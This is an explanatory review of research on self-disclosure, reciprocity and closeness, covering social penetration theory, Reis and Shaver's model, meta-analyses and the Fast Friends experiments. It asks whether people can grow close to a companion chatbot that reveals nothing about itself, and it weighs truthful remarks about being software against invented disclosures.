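# Self-disclosure, reciprocity and liking: can people grow close to an AI that reveals nothing in return?

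## What self-disclosure, reciprocity and closeness mean, and what theories predict

Self-disclosure means telling another party one's personal information, thoughts or feelings. Psychologists have studied it for more than half a century, partly because people who confide in each other tend to like each other more, and partly because several theories of close relationships treat exchanging confidences as a main way strangers become friends or partners. Nearly all of this research concerns pairs of people. Yet many users also say they feel close to a companion chatbot, a conversational AI used as a friend, partner or confidant. The chatbot has no childhood or job to reveal, although it can write fluently as if it had.

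Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she lost a promotion to a colleague three weeks ago and is still too ashamed to tell her husband. The chatbot could answer that hiding it must be tiring and ask what she fears he would say. That reply is supportive and contains nothing about the chatbot. Or it could offer the same sympathy and truthfully add that it is software, has never had a job or a husband, and is going only on what she has written. Or it could offer the sympathy along with a made-up memory of losing out on a job and keeping the news from its sister for a month.

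These replies need separate names because an experiment that compares the purely supportive reply with the made-up memory cannot show the effect of a truthful remark about being software. When the chatbot reveals nothing about itself, the exchange is a one-sided disclosure. The story about the sister is an invented disclosure, a statement by an AI about a life, memory or experience it has not had. The remark about being software is harder to classify because it gives information about the speaker, but whether that information is personal depends on what one thinks disclosure is for.

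### Disclosure, liking and closeness

Disclosures vary in depth (how intimate they are) and breadth (how much they cover, or how many topics they touch). The user's confession is deep and narrow. If she had talked all evening about her commute, her favourite films and the town she grew up in, her disclosures would have been broad and shallow.

Reciprocity means answering a disclosure with another, usually of similar depth. A friend who replied to the user with a failure of her own would be reciprocating, but one who only listened kindly and asked good questions would not. Social exchange theorists explain reciprocity as a way of restoring balance. Confiding makes a person vulnerable and gives the listener more information than they have in return, so the listener reveals something of about the same value. Reciprocity proved hard to test. The communication researcher Kathryn Dindia, introducing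 a sequential analysis of conversations, wrote that it remained a hypothesis after more than fifty studies because researchers had not measured it as they themselves defined it. For instance, two talkative people will both disclose a lot, so their scores will correlate even if neither is responding to the other.

Liking is a favourable feeling towards someone, which researchers usually measure with a short rating scale. Closeness is the connection people report feeling with someone. The two often occur together, but a person can like a new colleague very much without feeling close to her, or feel close to a brother they don't much like at the moment.

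Many of the experiments on people and on chatbots measure closeness with the Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS) scale, which Aron, Aron and Smollan introduced in 1992. The scale has a single item and takes less than a minute to complete. Respondents see seven pairs of circles, in which one circle stands for the self and the other for the partner, and pick the pair that best describes the relationship. The circles are apart in the first pair and overlap almost completely in the last.

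*Measuring the Closeness of Relationships* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2015) tested the scale on 772 American adults online and helps show what the scores mean in ordinary life. In one of its studies, 120 people rated either an acquaintance, a good friend or the person closest to them, and the average scores were 2.3, 3.7 and 5.2 respectively. A chatbot that scores 3.7 after one session has therefore matched the average for a good friend, although the same score may not mean the same thing after twenty minutes as it does after ten years.

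In the same researchers' largest study, of about 450 people, IOS closeness scores correlated at .79 with a questionnaire on love and at .56 with one on liking. The correlation with a set of items on self-disclosure was only .28, lower than the .61 for knowing the other person's goals. The correlation with self-disclosure was .57 in an earlier student sample, so the figure is unstable, but both values are too low for closeness and self-disclosure to be the same thing.

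The scale has weaknesses that matter for chatbots. *Continuous inclusion of other in the self*, which introduces a finer version of the scale, describes people as reluctant to report low scores on the standard one, so a modest score for a chatbot may be slightly inflated. However, the original paper's abstract, reproduced in Good Medicine's *The inclusion of other in the self scale (IOS)*, reports minimal correlations with social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good. The scale also measures only one person's view of the relationship. Researchers can compare both people's answers in a human pair, but with a chatbot they have only the user's.

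### Social penetration theory

In 1973, the social psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published the best-known account of how disclosure builds relationships. Their social penetration theory compares a personality to an onion. The outer layers are the public self, which anyone might learn about at a party. The core is private, and the layers around it are harder to get through. People become close as they let each other into deeper layers, mainly by talking about themselves.

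Altman and Taylor described four stages of a developing relationship. In orientation, people make small talk and are careful. In exploratory affective exchange, they start to give opinions and some feelings on safe subjects. In affective exchange, they talk about private matters and can criticise each other. In stable exchange, each can say nearly anything and largely predict how the other will take it. According to the outline of *Social Penetration Theory* from A First Look at Communication Theory, self-disclosure deepens quickly at the start and then slows sharply, and most relationships stall before the final stage. A couple who can discuss one painful subject and nothing else have not reached that stage, because it requires breadth as well as depth. The reference publisher EBSCO describes a possible fifth stage, depenetration, in which people withdraw from intimate sharing, often because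 the drawbacks have come to outweigh the benefits.

Costs and benefits are the engine of the theory. Altman and Taylor took this part from the social exchange theory of John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, in which people estimate an outcome, rewards minus costs, and compare it with two standards. One is the comparison level, the threshold above which an outcome seems attractive to that person, given past relationships. The other is the comparison level of alternatives, the best outcome currently available elsewhere. In the theory's shorthand, people disclose most freely when

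outcome > comparison level of alternatives > comparison level.

This means the relationship is better than the alternatives, which would also be satisfying if it went badly. People stay in relationships that do not satisfy them because the alternatives look worse.

Reciprocity matters most early in a relationship. When two people hardly know each other, answering one disclosure with another shows that both are willing to take a risk, and someone who keeps hearing secrets without sharing any soon looks suspicious. Old friends can spend a whole evening on one person's troubles without the other having to disclose as much in return, but over the life of the relationship both still have to confide in each other. As A First Look at Communication Theory summarizes it, lasting intimacy requires "continual and mutual vulnerability".

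The two parts of the theory make different predictions about the user and her unmentioned promotion. Telling a chatbot carries little risk, since it won't look disappointed or mention the promotion to her mother-in-law, and the best alternative, telling her husband, frightens her. On rewards and costs alone, she should tell the chatbot a great deal, and quickly. On mutual vulnerability, telling it should produce little closeness, because only she is revealing anything. Deep disclosure to a chatbot would therefore not by itself refute the theory, but deep and lasting closeness to one that never reveals anything would be a serious problem for it.

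Critics have disputed both parts. Altman himself later argued that people want privacy as well as openness and move back and forth between them, which conflicts with the idea of steady progress toward deeper disclosure. Paul Wright, who studies friendship, believes some friendships become so close that self-centred calculations stop mattering. The objection most relevant to chatbots comes from Sandra Petronio, who developed a theory of how people manage private information and thinks it simplistic to equate disclosure with closeness.

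### The interpersonal process model

Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver had a similar complaint, and in 1988 they proposed an alternative to the onion model. In *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, Reis (2007) recalled their model as partly an antidote to theories that equated intimacy with self-disclosure. A disclosure may not suit the moment or the listener, and the listener may exploit it. In their model, intimacy depends on how the listener responds. Counselling Connection, a counselling website, quotes their definition of intimacy as a process in which someone communicates personal feelings and information to another person "who responds warmly and sympathetically".

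The process starts when one person reveals something that matters to her and her partner responds. She then interprets the response, and she feels close to the extent that she finds understanding, validation and caring in it. Understanding means that the partner has grasped who she is and what her situation is, validation means that he or she sees value in her, and caring means that he or she feels warmly towards her and supports what she needs. Together these make up perceived responsiveness. Over many such exchanges, the impressions settle into a general sense of how close the relationship is.

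The word "perceived" matters a great deal here. Reis drew on research into social support, where believing that help is available predicts well-being better than objective records of help do. In studies of married couples by Reis and Cheryl Carmichael, a spouse's high opinion of their partner made the partner happier only to the extent that the partner felt it. If the same holds for conversations with software, a user could feel close to a chatbot that doesn't care about her, as long as she reads its responses as caring.

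That step is open to question, because Reis also held that perceptions of support are rooted in how partners really behave, and that most people judge fairly well how others feel about them. Perceived responsiveness also includes the belief that a partner will actively help when needed. A user may have good grounds to think that a chatbot has followed her story, but none to expect it to come to the hospital if she falls ill. She could rate it high on understanding and low on this kind of caring, and a short questionnaire that averages the items would hide the difference.

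Reis and Shaver's model is also ambiguous about the role of the listener's own disclosures, which matters a good deal for chatbots. In *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process*, Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998) include disclosing personally relevant information among the ways the listener responds in the model. Yet Reis and Shaver ranked the speaker's interpretation above anything the listener actually does. The model could therefore mean that a partner's disclosure helps only as a sign of responsiveness, in which case good listening could replace it, or that disclosure contributes to intimacy in its own right.

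Laurenceau and colleagues had data that bear on the choice. They asked students to fill in a short record after every social interaction of ten minutes or more, and kept the conversations between two people. For each conversation they had ratings of how much the student disclosed, how much the partner seemed to disclose, how responsive the partner seemed and how close the student felt. They first fitted an equation of this form for each student and then averaged the coefficients:

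closeness = b₀ + b₁ × own disclosure + b₂ × partner's disclosure + error.

They then added perceived responsiveness to the equation. If a partner's disclosure increases closeness only by making the partner seem responsive, its coefficient, b₂, should then fall to zero. In the larger of their two studies, with 89 students and 3,955 conversations over two weeks, the standardised coefficient fell only from .40 to .32. The coefficient for the student's own disclosure fell from .31 to .22, and the one for perceived responsiveness was .36. On those figures, responsiveness accounts for about a fifth of the link between a partner's disclosure and closeness. The smaller study, which measured responsiveness only as feeling accepted, found a smaller share.

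This counts against the view that listening can fully replace disclosing, but it is far from decisive. The same student supplied every rating minutes after the conversation, so a conversation that went well may have raised them all. Three items may also be too few to measure responsiveness well, in which case the coefficient for disclosure would include some of its effect. Finally, the analysis covers conversations in which people with plenty to disclose did so to varying degrees, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a partner who never says anything personal.

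In the same diaries, Laurenceau and colleagues found that students' own disclosures of emotion predicted closeness (.37), but their disclosures of fact did not (−.01). The analysis did not test whether this also holds for what the partner discloses. If it does, a chatbot's remark that it is a language model would be expected to add little closeness, because it discloses a fact rather than an emotion.

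### Social rules for machines, and one-way bonds

Neither theory was developed with computers in mind. A separate line of research holds that people treat computers as social actors, meaning that they apply human rules to interactions with machines, according to a PsyPost report on chatbot research. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, cite standard findings that people tend to be polite to technology and respond differently to male and female computer voices. One evolutionary explanation is that human brains prioritize anything that looks social, so people react before thinking about what it is. In one model that Smith and colleagues discuss, users later reflect that they are dealing with a machine, and their feeling of connection weakens. According to that model, lonely people may skip this reflection.

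The oldest example, ELIZA, involved one-sided disclosure. Joseph Weizenbaum built the program in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist by turning people's own sentences back on them, and it disclosed nothing about itself. People who used it still reported feeling that it understood them, and some asked for time alone with it. This is an anecdote about a novelty, but it shows that some feeling of connection can arise without any disclosure from the other side.

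Parasocial bonds are attachments to people or characters who cannot or do not return them, such as celebrities and figures in novels. Smith and colleagues cite these bonds as a reason to expect that people could feel close to chatbots, but note that a chatbot answers. The two cases also differ in who learns about whom. A fan may know about the divorces and pets of a singer who has never heard of the fan. With a chatbot that says nothing about itself, the user shares secrets and learns nothing in return. Parasocial bonds therefore support the claim that closeness doesn't need a returned feeling. They give much weaker support to the claim that closeness doesn't need a life on the other side, because a fan has a life to follow, whether real or fictional.

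### Predictions for a partner that never discloses

The table applies each theory to the three replies the chatbot might have given to the news about the promotion. Most of the theories were about people, so applying them to a chatbot extends them.

| Account | Support, nothing about itself | Support plus a true remark about being software | Support plus an invented memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social penetration theory | The user may tell a great deal, but closeness stalls because only she is vulnerable | Little gain: the fact is public and puts nothing at risk | Closeness grows while she believes the memory |
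| Interpersonal process model | Closeness grows if she feels understood, validated and cared for | No gain in itself, and a loss if the caring now seems hollow | A gain mainly if the memory makes her feel better understood |
| Computers as social actors | Some warmth, but less than for a chatbot that returns the confidence, as the social rule requires | She treats it as a disclosure and tends to answer in kind | The same, and more strongly, because the memory is more intimate |
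| Parasocial bonds | Little to become attached to | A thin character | A character with a past, which can appeal even when she knows it is fiction |

The most useful experiment would keep the chatbot's support identical and vary only what it says about itself. The stronger reading of the interpersonal process model predicts that any difference in closeness should disappear once researchers control for how responsive the chatbot seemed. The other accounts allow some difference to remain. The test is fair only if researchers measure perceived responsiveness, because otherwise a defender of the model can always say that the disclosure worked by making the chatbot seem to care.

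The theories also differ in what they predict over time. Under social penetration theory, a first conversation with a partner who reveals nothing can still be pleasant, but the gap between a disclosing and a non-disclosing partner should widen over weeks as disclosures go unmatched. A single twenty-minute session can hardly test that. The theories also differ on how much beliefs about the partner matter. If people apply social rules automatically, telling them that they are talking to an AI should change little. On the interpersonal process model, the label matters once it makes kind words look like mere output. If an invented memory still affects users who know it is invented, mutual vulnerability cannot explain the effect, since they know that nobody has taken a risk.

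### Felt closeness and a relationship

All these predictions are about what the user feels. A high IOS score doesn't show whether she has a relationship with the chatbot, just as a fan's devotion to a singer doesn't show whether they are friends.

Smith and colleagues, who study relationships, apply their field's definitions to the question. Any relationship requires at least interdependence, meaning that each party's actions affect the other. A user and a chatbot easily meet this requirement, since what the user types changes what the chatbot writes, and what the chatbot writes can comfort or hurt the user. For a relationship to be close, this influence must also be strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting.

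Frequency is the easiest of these to meet. Microsoft judges its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, and the average rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth, which is more than in many human conversations. Relationships with chatbots can also last. In one survey of 92 companion chatbot users, they had lasted just under six months on average. Smith and colleagues' reservation was about memory, because a long human relationship builds on its own history and users complained of having to remind their chatbots of basic facts such as their names. The result for diversity was mixed. The conversations cover sex, health, science and the news, but the pair can only talk, and cannot cook a meal or raise a child together.

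The comparison fails on strength. Some users say they have changed their habits on a chatbot's advice, so a chatbot can influence a user considerably, but the user changes little about the chatbot beyond what it says to her. Her words do not change the underlying model, and the chatbot has no tangible needs for which she could give anything up. Smith and colleagues expected technology to overcome the limits on memory and physical presence before long. They considered the lack of mutuality the greatest difference, and linked it to the fact that users do not experience being chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise, since the program accepts everyone who downloads it.

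The sociologist Allison Pugh, quoted in They Say / I Blog's *Looking for human connections* (2024), writes that there is no human relationship "when one half of the encounter is a machine". Taken literally, this is hard to dispute because it is close to true by definition. Someone who values a chatbot companion can agree that the relationship is not a human one and still ask why that should make it worthless.

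The best case for such bonds starts from what close relationships give people, which includes a feeling of connection, support in bad times and room to grow. Smith and colleagues grant that chatbots can supply some of each. If people feel close to others because they perceive them as responsive, it seems arbitrary to dismiss the same perception when software produces it. Users need not be fooled, either. Smith and colleagues describe a "dual consciousness", in which people know that the chatbot cannot care for them and still feel connected to it. One Replika user, well aware of talking to an app, wrote that "she does genuinely make me happy". *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) describes many users as finding both solace and entertainment in these relationships, and contrasts this with a common public reaction of judgment and discomfort. It can even be an advantage that the chatbot has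 no needs. The woman who was ashamed to tell her husband may find it easier to speak to something that cannot be disappointed in her and that she will owe nothing.

This is a good argument that the comfort is real and worth having, but it doesn't address the losses Smith and colleagues have in mind, which are also about function. People benefit from supporting others, and sacrificing for a partner can improve the relationship for the person who makes the sacrifice. A chatbot gives its user almost no opportunity to do either. How much she loses probably depends on who else is in her life. If she still looks after friends and a husband, she has other people who need her, but the loss could be large for someone whose main confidant is the chatbot.

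## Meta-analyses of disclosure and liking between people

The diary studies linked a partner's disclosure to closeness, but they didn't control who told whom what. Psychologists had been running experiments on the question since the 1970s, along with many surveys. In 1994 Nancy Collins and Lynn Miller pooled the results in a meta-analysis, *Self-Disclosure and Liking*, which is still the usual citation for the claim that disclosure makes people like each other.

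Collins and Miller distinguished three claims that are easy to confuse, and found support for each: we like people who disclose to us, we disclose to people we already like, and we come to like people because we have disclosed to them. The effect size d in the table is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation.

| Claim | d | Amount of evidence | Must the partner disclose? |
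|---|---|---|---|
| We like people who disclose to us | 0.28 | 94 effect sizes | Yes |
| We disclose to people we like | roughly 0.7 | about 30 effect sizes | No |
| We like people to whom we have disclosed | roughly 0.3 | 5 studies | No |

This section separates the three claims because they apply differently to a chatbot, as the last column shows. A chatbot that reveals nothing about itself cannot benefit from the first effect, but it could still benefit from the other two, because they depend only on what the user tells it.

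### Liking people who disclose to us

The average effect was 0.281, but it varied widely by type of study. It was 0.845 in correlational studies, where researchers measured disclosure and liking without manipulating either, and 0.272 in well-controlled experiments. In field studies it was negative, meaning that people liked the more intimate discloser less.

One way to get a feel for these numbers is to imagine drawing one person at random from those who heard intimate disclosures and one from those who heard superficial ones. How often does the first like their partner more than the second likes theirs? If liking follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the difference between the two people has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the answer is

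probability = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a d of 0.27, d/√2 is 0.19 and the probability is about 58%. For 0.845 it is about 72.5%. With no effect at all it would be 50%. So in the experiments, intimate disclosure moved the odds from a coin toss to slightly better than that. On a seven-point liking scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, it would add about a third of a point.

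The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much disclosure causes liking. People confide in those they like, so correlational studies also include the effect of liking on disclosure. Shared interests or a relaxed setting can also increase both, and the same person often reports on both. Surveys of chatbot users have all these problems, so a correlation between reported personal exchanges and liking for the chatbot doesn't show that the exchanges caused the liking.

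The negative result in field studies probably occurs because the disclosures seem inappropriate. In a typical laboratory experiment, two strangers have agreed to get to know each other, so a personal remark fits the occasion. In a field study, the discloser may walk up to people in a public place. If a stranger at a bus stop starts describing his divorce, listeners may wonder what is wrong with him or what he wants. A disclosure that is too intimate for the stage of the relationship can therefore make people like the discloser less.

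The effect was stronger in studies that varied the intimacy of the disclosures than in studies that varied the amount. It was also somewhat stronger for women who disclosed than for men.

The link between disclosure and liking was also stronger when listeners thought the discloser had chosen them specially. Hearing a story the speaker has "never told anyone" is more flattering than hearing the same story when the speaker tells it to everyone. In *Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication*, Kashian, Jang and colleagues (2017) examined this question for people talking online. They start from evidence that the medium influences both the reasons people see behind a disclosure and their affection for the discloser.

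Since a chatbot accepts every user, it can't easily make any of them feel chosen. It could do so by presenting an invented disclosure as a secret, but only until the user realizes that it may tell the next person the same secret.

### What the experiments did not test

The strongest experiments in Collins and Miller's meta-analysis show that people like someone who opens up to them, but they don't show whether disclosing in return adds to that liking. Participants met, heard or read a partner who disclosed at a high or a low level, then rated how much they liked the partner. They disclosed in return only after the rating, if at all, so the exchange was still one-sided in both groups when liking was measured. The experiments therefore don't support the common use of Collins and Miller as evidence that mutual disclosure increases liking.

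A second gap matters even more for chatbots. The comparison was mostly between more and less intimate disclosure, so someone in the low-disclosure group might still have heard about the partner's courses and favourite films. The 58% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a comparison between a partner who discloses and one who reveals nothing.

Later researchers have worked on both gaps. The turn-taking experiments, which include *The benefits of turn-taking reciprocal self-disclosure in get-acquainted interactions*, compare pairs who take turns disclosing with pairs in which one person discloses while the other listens. *Reciprocal Self-Disclosure* (2023) examines the narrower question of how it comes across when a listener responds to someone's news with similar news of their own. Its four studies drew on 1,200 Reddit conversations and more than 1,400 people from two online panels.

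Listeners were reluctant to reply with a comparable experience of their own, especially to good news, apparently because they feared drawing attention away from the speaker. The people who had shared the news minded much less. When the news was bad, they found a reply with a comparable experience more responsive than a reply without one, and even a more extreme story seemed more responsive than no disclosure. When the news was good, they found replies with and without a comparable experience about equally responsive. The listener's story did harm only when it outdid the speaker's good news.

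On this evidence, the woman who lost the promotion would probably feel better understood by a friend who had once lost one too than by one who only sympathized. However, the outcome measured was perceived responsiveness, not liking or closeness. The finding also fits the interpretation of Reis and Shaver's model in which a listener's disclosure helps because it is a sign of understanding. The reply that worked best for bad news was to share a comparable experience, and a chatbot has none to share.

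### Whether one disclosure prompts another

A partner's disclosure could also increase liking indirectly, by leading people to say more about themselves, which may in turn make them like the partner more. Kathryn Dindia and Mike Allen examined the first step in a 1995 meta-analysis, which most readers know through Dindia's later summary, *Sex Differences in Self-Disclosure, Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure, and Self-Disclosure and Liking*. They pooled more than sixty studies and found a correlation of roughly .3 between one person's disclosure and their partner's.

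Pooling the studies doesn't fully answer Dindia's earlier complaint about how researchers measured reciprocity, because a meta-analysis inherits the measures of the studies in it. Pairs of talkative people can still inflate the correlation. To show that one disclosure prompts another, a researcher needs something like

P(B discloses, given that A just did) − P(B discloses, given that A did not).

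If B discloses in 40% of turns whatever A has just said, the difference is zero, however talkative the pair.

Dindia and colleagues (1997), in *Self-Disclosure in Spouse and Stranger Interaction*, used a design that deals with the problem in another way. Forty men and women each talked with six strangers and with their own spouse, on three occasions. When the same person talks with many partners, researchers can split what A tells B into parts:

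How much person A discloses to person B is the sum of the overall average, how open A usually is, how much people usually disclose to B, and what is specific to A's relationship with B.

Reciprocity in the strict sense is a correlation between how much more A discloses to B than to other people and how much more B discloses to A than to other people. Two people who are open with everyone therefore don't count as evidence of reciprocity.

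Experiments avoid the confusion more simply, because the experimenter decides what the partner discloses. This version of reciprocity also carries over most easily to a chatbot, since a designer can decide what the program says about itself. But a partner's disclosure can prompt more disclosure without increasing liking, because a person may confide in return only out of politeness.

A rough calculation suggests that the indirect route, in which a chatbot's disclosures lead users to disclose more and therefore like it more, is weak. A d of 0.3 for liking someone after disclosing to them corresponds to a correlation of about .15. Multiplying this by the .3 for reciprocity gives about .045, or a d of roughly 0.09, which is a third of the direct effect of hearing a disclosure. The calculation assumes that both links are causal and that they combine by multiplication, which may well be wrong.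 Still, if a chatbot that discloses is much more likeable than one that doesn't, the main reason is unlikely to be that users told it more.

### Liking someone after confiding in them

The claim that people come to like those they disclose to has the least research behind it, but it matters most for a user who confides in a machine. If this is true, she might grow fond of a chatbot simply by telling it about a promotion, even though it has told her nothing in return.

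There are several reasons to expect people to like someone more after confiding in them. People work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, so someone who has just told a secret may conclude that she must trust the listener. Talking about a painful matter can also be a relief, and she may credit the listener for it. Or she may simply like the listener for reacting kindly. This last explanation has nothing to do with disclosure itself, but it is very hard to separate from the others in an ordinary conversation, because people who disclose more also give the listener more to be kind about.

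In one of the five studies behind Collins and Miller's estimate, *Self-disclosure and liking during initial encounters* (Burger, 1981), participants had a short structured interaction with a tape recording presented as another person. A week later, Burger told them how intimate they had been, truthfully in some cases and falsely in others. This feedback influenced how much they said they liked the other person.

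A tape can't adjust its reactions to what someone has just said, so the feedback cannot have worked through a kinder response. The participants who received false feedback also hadn't disclosed what they were told they had. The feedback changed their belief about their own behaviour. People seem to be able to like a partner more because they think they opened up to them, even when the partner is a machine.

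There are two problems with applying this to chatbots. First, Burger's participants thought the voice belonged to a person. Second, the inference from "I told her" to "I must like her" is convincing only when there is no better explanation, and a chatbot user usually has one, such as that the chatbot was available at two in the morning and couldn't tell her husband. If she attributes her openness to privacy, she doesn't need to attribute it to affection for the chatbot. The privacy that makes it easy to confide in a machine could therefore weaken the effect of confiding on liking.

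Five studies are too few to show which of these considerations matters most. If each had 60 participants, or 300 in all, the standard error of d would be about 0.12, and a 95% confidence interval around 0.3 would run from just under 0.1 to just over 0.5. That range includes effects too small to notice and effects nearly twice as large as the one for hearing a disclosure. If another five studies of the same size had found no effect and gone unpublished, the average across all ten would be 0.15.

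The claim that we disclose to people we like has much more evidence behind it. At roughly 0.7, this effect is the largest of the three, although correlational studies probably inflate it as they inflate the first. It also makes the other two harder to test. In chat logs or surveys, the users who confide most in a chatbot would also be the fondest of it, whether confiding made them like it or they liked it from the start. The two effects could also reinforce each other, as a user who likes the chatbot tells it more and then likes it more as a result. To find out whether confiding increases liking, researchers would have to randomly assign people to tell the same chatbot something intimate or something trivial, while keeping its replies equally warm.

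### Counsellors, who mostly do not disclose

In counselling, unlike most human relationships, it is normal for one partner to reveal nothing, so research on counsellors comes closest to a human test of one-sided disclosure. Hill, Knox and Pinto-Coelho (2018), in *Therapist Self-Disclosure and Immediacy*, cite a review in which self-disclosures made up 0% to 4% of therapists' responses, and a study of eight experienced therapists in which they made up 1%. Even these counts include remarks about the therapy relationship as well as about the therapist's own life.

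Therapists have long disagreed about whether to disclose things about themselves to clients. Psychoanalysts traditionally wanted the therapist to be a blank screen onto which clients could project their feelings, while humanistic therapists thought that a therapist's openness and genuineness helped to cure people. *The impact of counselor self-disclosure on clients* (Henretty, Currier and colleagues, 2014) pooled 53 studies that compared counsellors who disclosed with counsellors who did not. The experiments Collins and Miller reviewed largely lack this comparison with no disclosure.

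When counsellors disclosed, people viewed them more favourably and rated themselves as more likely to disclose in turn. The average benefit in this literature is slight, however, and depends a good deal on what the counsellor reveals. Henretty and colleagues found favourable effects for disclosures that showed a similarity between counsellor and client, had negative content, or concerned the counsellor's experiences, especially those outside therapy. Showing a similarity also made people more willing to come back.

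A counsellor's story about once losing a promotion herself would be negative, similar to the woman's and drawn from the counsellor's life outside the room. A chatbot can tell such a story only by inventing it. If it truthfully says that it is software and has never had a job, it is disclosing a difference. In experiments on therapists, disclosures of difference were received less well than disclosures of similarity. This evidence suggests that a user would like the chatbot less after the honest remark than after the invented story, at least while the user believes the story.

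Hill and colleagues describe a client who had trouble trusting her therapist and thought he would not understand her struggle with drugs. She asked whether he had ever tried street drugs, and he told her that he had. She was shocked, and then felt closer to him and respected him more. She said it made him "sort of a kindred spirit in a way", and the relationship felt more balanced to her. This is one client's recollection of a disclosure that helped, so it does not show how often disclosures help.

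Hill and colleagues also separate disclosures about the therapist's life from immediacy, which means talking with the client about the relationship between them as it happens. A therapist might ask how the client feels talking about this with her, or apologize for a clumsy remark. In three successful cases with experienced therapists who worked in this style, immediacy made up 12%, 34% and 38% of what the therapist said, compared with about 5% for other therapists.

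This suggests that a listener can be personal without revealing a private life, and a chatbot can do some of this. It can honestly ask how the user feels about telling it something, or admit that it misread her last message. It would have more difficulty with other examples from Hill and colleagues, such as a therapist saying she is annoyed by a client's lateness.

The 53 counselling studies are weaker evidence than you might expect from their number. Hill and colleagues point out that most of the work in earlier reviews was analogue research, in which people respond to a stand-in for therapy. In the studies that Henretty and colleagues pooled, the "session" ranged from a written transcript to a real meeting, and the results varied with the type of session. Reading two versions of a transcript and rating the counsellor is very different from confiding in one for a year. In real therapy, clients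 tend to find disclosures helpful at the time, but that doesn't show whether they get better.

A client who knows nothing about her counsellor still assumes that the counsellor has a personal life and keeps it private for professional reasons. That assumption may partly substitute for disclosure in helping her feel close to the counsellor. A user who knows that a chatbot has nothing to hold back cannot make the same assumption.

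### Publication bias and old studies

Journals prefer positive results, so a meta-analysis of published studies can overestimate an effect. Henretty and colleagues found a sign of a related problem in the counselling studies, where results varied with whether the researchers were biased for or against disclosure. In the neighbouring field of therapists' skill in working across cultures, *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* found an average correlation of .67 in published studies but only .28 in unpublished dissertations. The disclosure studies don't necessarily have a gap of the same size.

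The modest average in the experiments on liking people who disclose is somewhat reassuring about publication bias. An experiment with 30 people in each group reaches statistical significance only if it finds a d of about 0.5 or more. If most experiments were about that size and journals had published only significant results, the average would have been well above 0.272, so many of the pooled results must have been non-significant. Some inflation may remain, and the true effect could be 0.15 or 0.2, but it is less likely to be zero. Only five studies measured liking after confiding, which is too few for this indirect check or for the standard statistical tests for missing studies, which need at least about ten.

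The age of the experiments is a separate problem. Aron, in *The experimental generation of interpersonal closeness*, dates them mainly to the 1970s and 1980s. Talking to strangers about one's mental health or sex life was more unusual then, so a disclosure that seemed highly intimate or even excessive in 1975 might not seem so now. The experiments also mostly concern first meetings. Disclosure may affect liking differently after three months than after a few minutes, because by then the listener has heard the stories before.

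Later meta-analyses have mostly addressed other questions. *Self-disclosure in social media and psychological well-being* (Chu, Sun and Jiang, 2023) pooled 38 studies, but the outcome was the discloser's well-being rather than liking. *Meta-Analyzing People's Self-Disclosure of Sexual Information to Romantic Partners* (2025) combined data on 9,239 people to study how much they disclose about sex and what makes them more or less likely to do so.

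*Dimensions of couples' sexual communication, relationship satisfaction, and sexual satisfaction* is the most informative later meta-analysis for this question, covering 93 studies and more than 38,000 people in relationships. Relationship satisfaction correlated at .28 with sexual self-disclosure, .31 with the frequency of sexual communication and .43 with its quality. The topic is narrow, and these are correlations among established couples, so happy couples may simply talk better. But satisfaction was more strongly related to how well partners talked than to how much they revealed, as Reis and Shaver would have expected. A chatbot with nothing to reveal can offer good communication but not self-disclosure.

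## Experiments with pairs of people, mutual and one-sided

In most of the older experiments, participants rated their partner before disclosing anything personal themselves. Later researchers paired strangers for live conversations and controlled who disclosed to whom. Their experiments come closer to showing what people lose when only one person discloses.

### The Fast Friends procedure

The standard way to make strangers feel close in a laboratory is the Fast Friends procedure, which Aron and colleagues published in 1997. Each pair gets 36 paper slips, divided into three sets, with a question or short task on each slip. They take turns reading a slip aloud, and both respond before they go on to the next. The questions include "What do you value most in a friendship?" and "What is your most treasured memory?" The slips get more personal within each set and from one set to the next. The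 experimenter moves every pair on to the next set after 15 minutes, so even slow pairs reach some of the most personal questions.

In the first published experiment, 50 pairs of psychology students did the exercise during a class, some with the personal slips and others with slips that led only to small talk. Afterwards the students moved apart, rated their closeness on the IOS scale and answered two direct questions about how close they felt. The combined score, out of seven, averaged 4.06 after the personal slips and 3.25 after small talk (d = 0.88). With an effect of that size, a random student from the personal group would feel closer to their partner than a random student from the small-talk group about 73% of the time.

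The researchers also tried to bring partners closer by matching people who didn't disagree on anything important, telling them to expect that they and their partner would like each other, and making closeness an explicit goal. None of these made a significant difference. Closeness may therefore depend more on what strangers say to each other than on what an experimenter leads them to expect, although everyone in these studies expected a human partner.

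The effect is probably smaller than the first experiment suggested. *Not such fast friends?* (Leckfor, Wood and colleagues, 2025) used the same slips with many more people, and among the 160 pairs who talked face to face, d for closeness was 0.50. Average closeness after the personal questions was 3.25, the same as after small talk in Aron's class. One possible reason is that Aron's students had signed up for an exercise "designed to help you get close", with a partner the researchers said would suit them. Closeness scores for chatbots, including those from later chatbot versions of Fast Friends, therefore mean little without a human comparison group in the same experiment.

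Aron and colleagues wanted the exercise to create a temporary feeling of closeness, not a relationship. One pair from an earlier, longer version got married, but that isn't a typical result.

### Taking turns

Fast Friends can't show that disclosure has to be mutual, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for this. Both people took turns in the small-talk pairs too, so the two groups differed in how personal the conversation was.

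In *Taking turns*, Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013) had pairs of strangers hold two conversations using a structured set of questions. In some pairs, both people asked and answered questions throughout. In the others, one person disclosed while the other listened in the first conversation, and they swapped roles for the second. Everyone rated the experience after each conversation.

After the first conversation, the people who had taken turns liked each other more, felt closer, thought they were more alike and had enjoyed themselves more. These differences remained after the second conversation, which is surprising because by then everyone in the other group had also both disclosed and listened. If closeness depended only on how much each person had told and heard, the differences should have disappeared.

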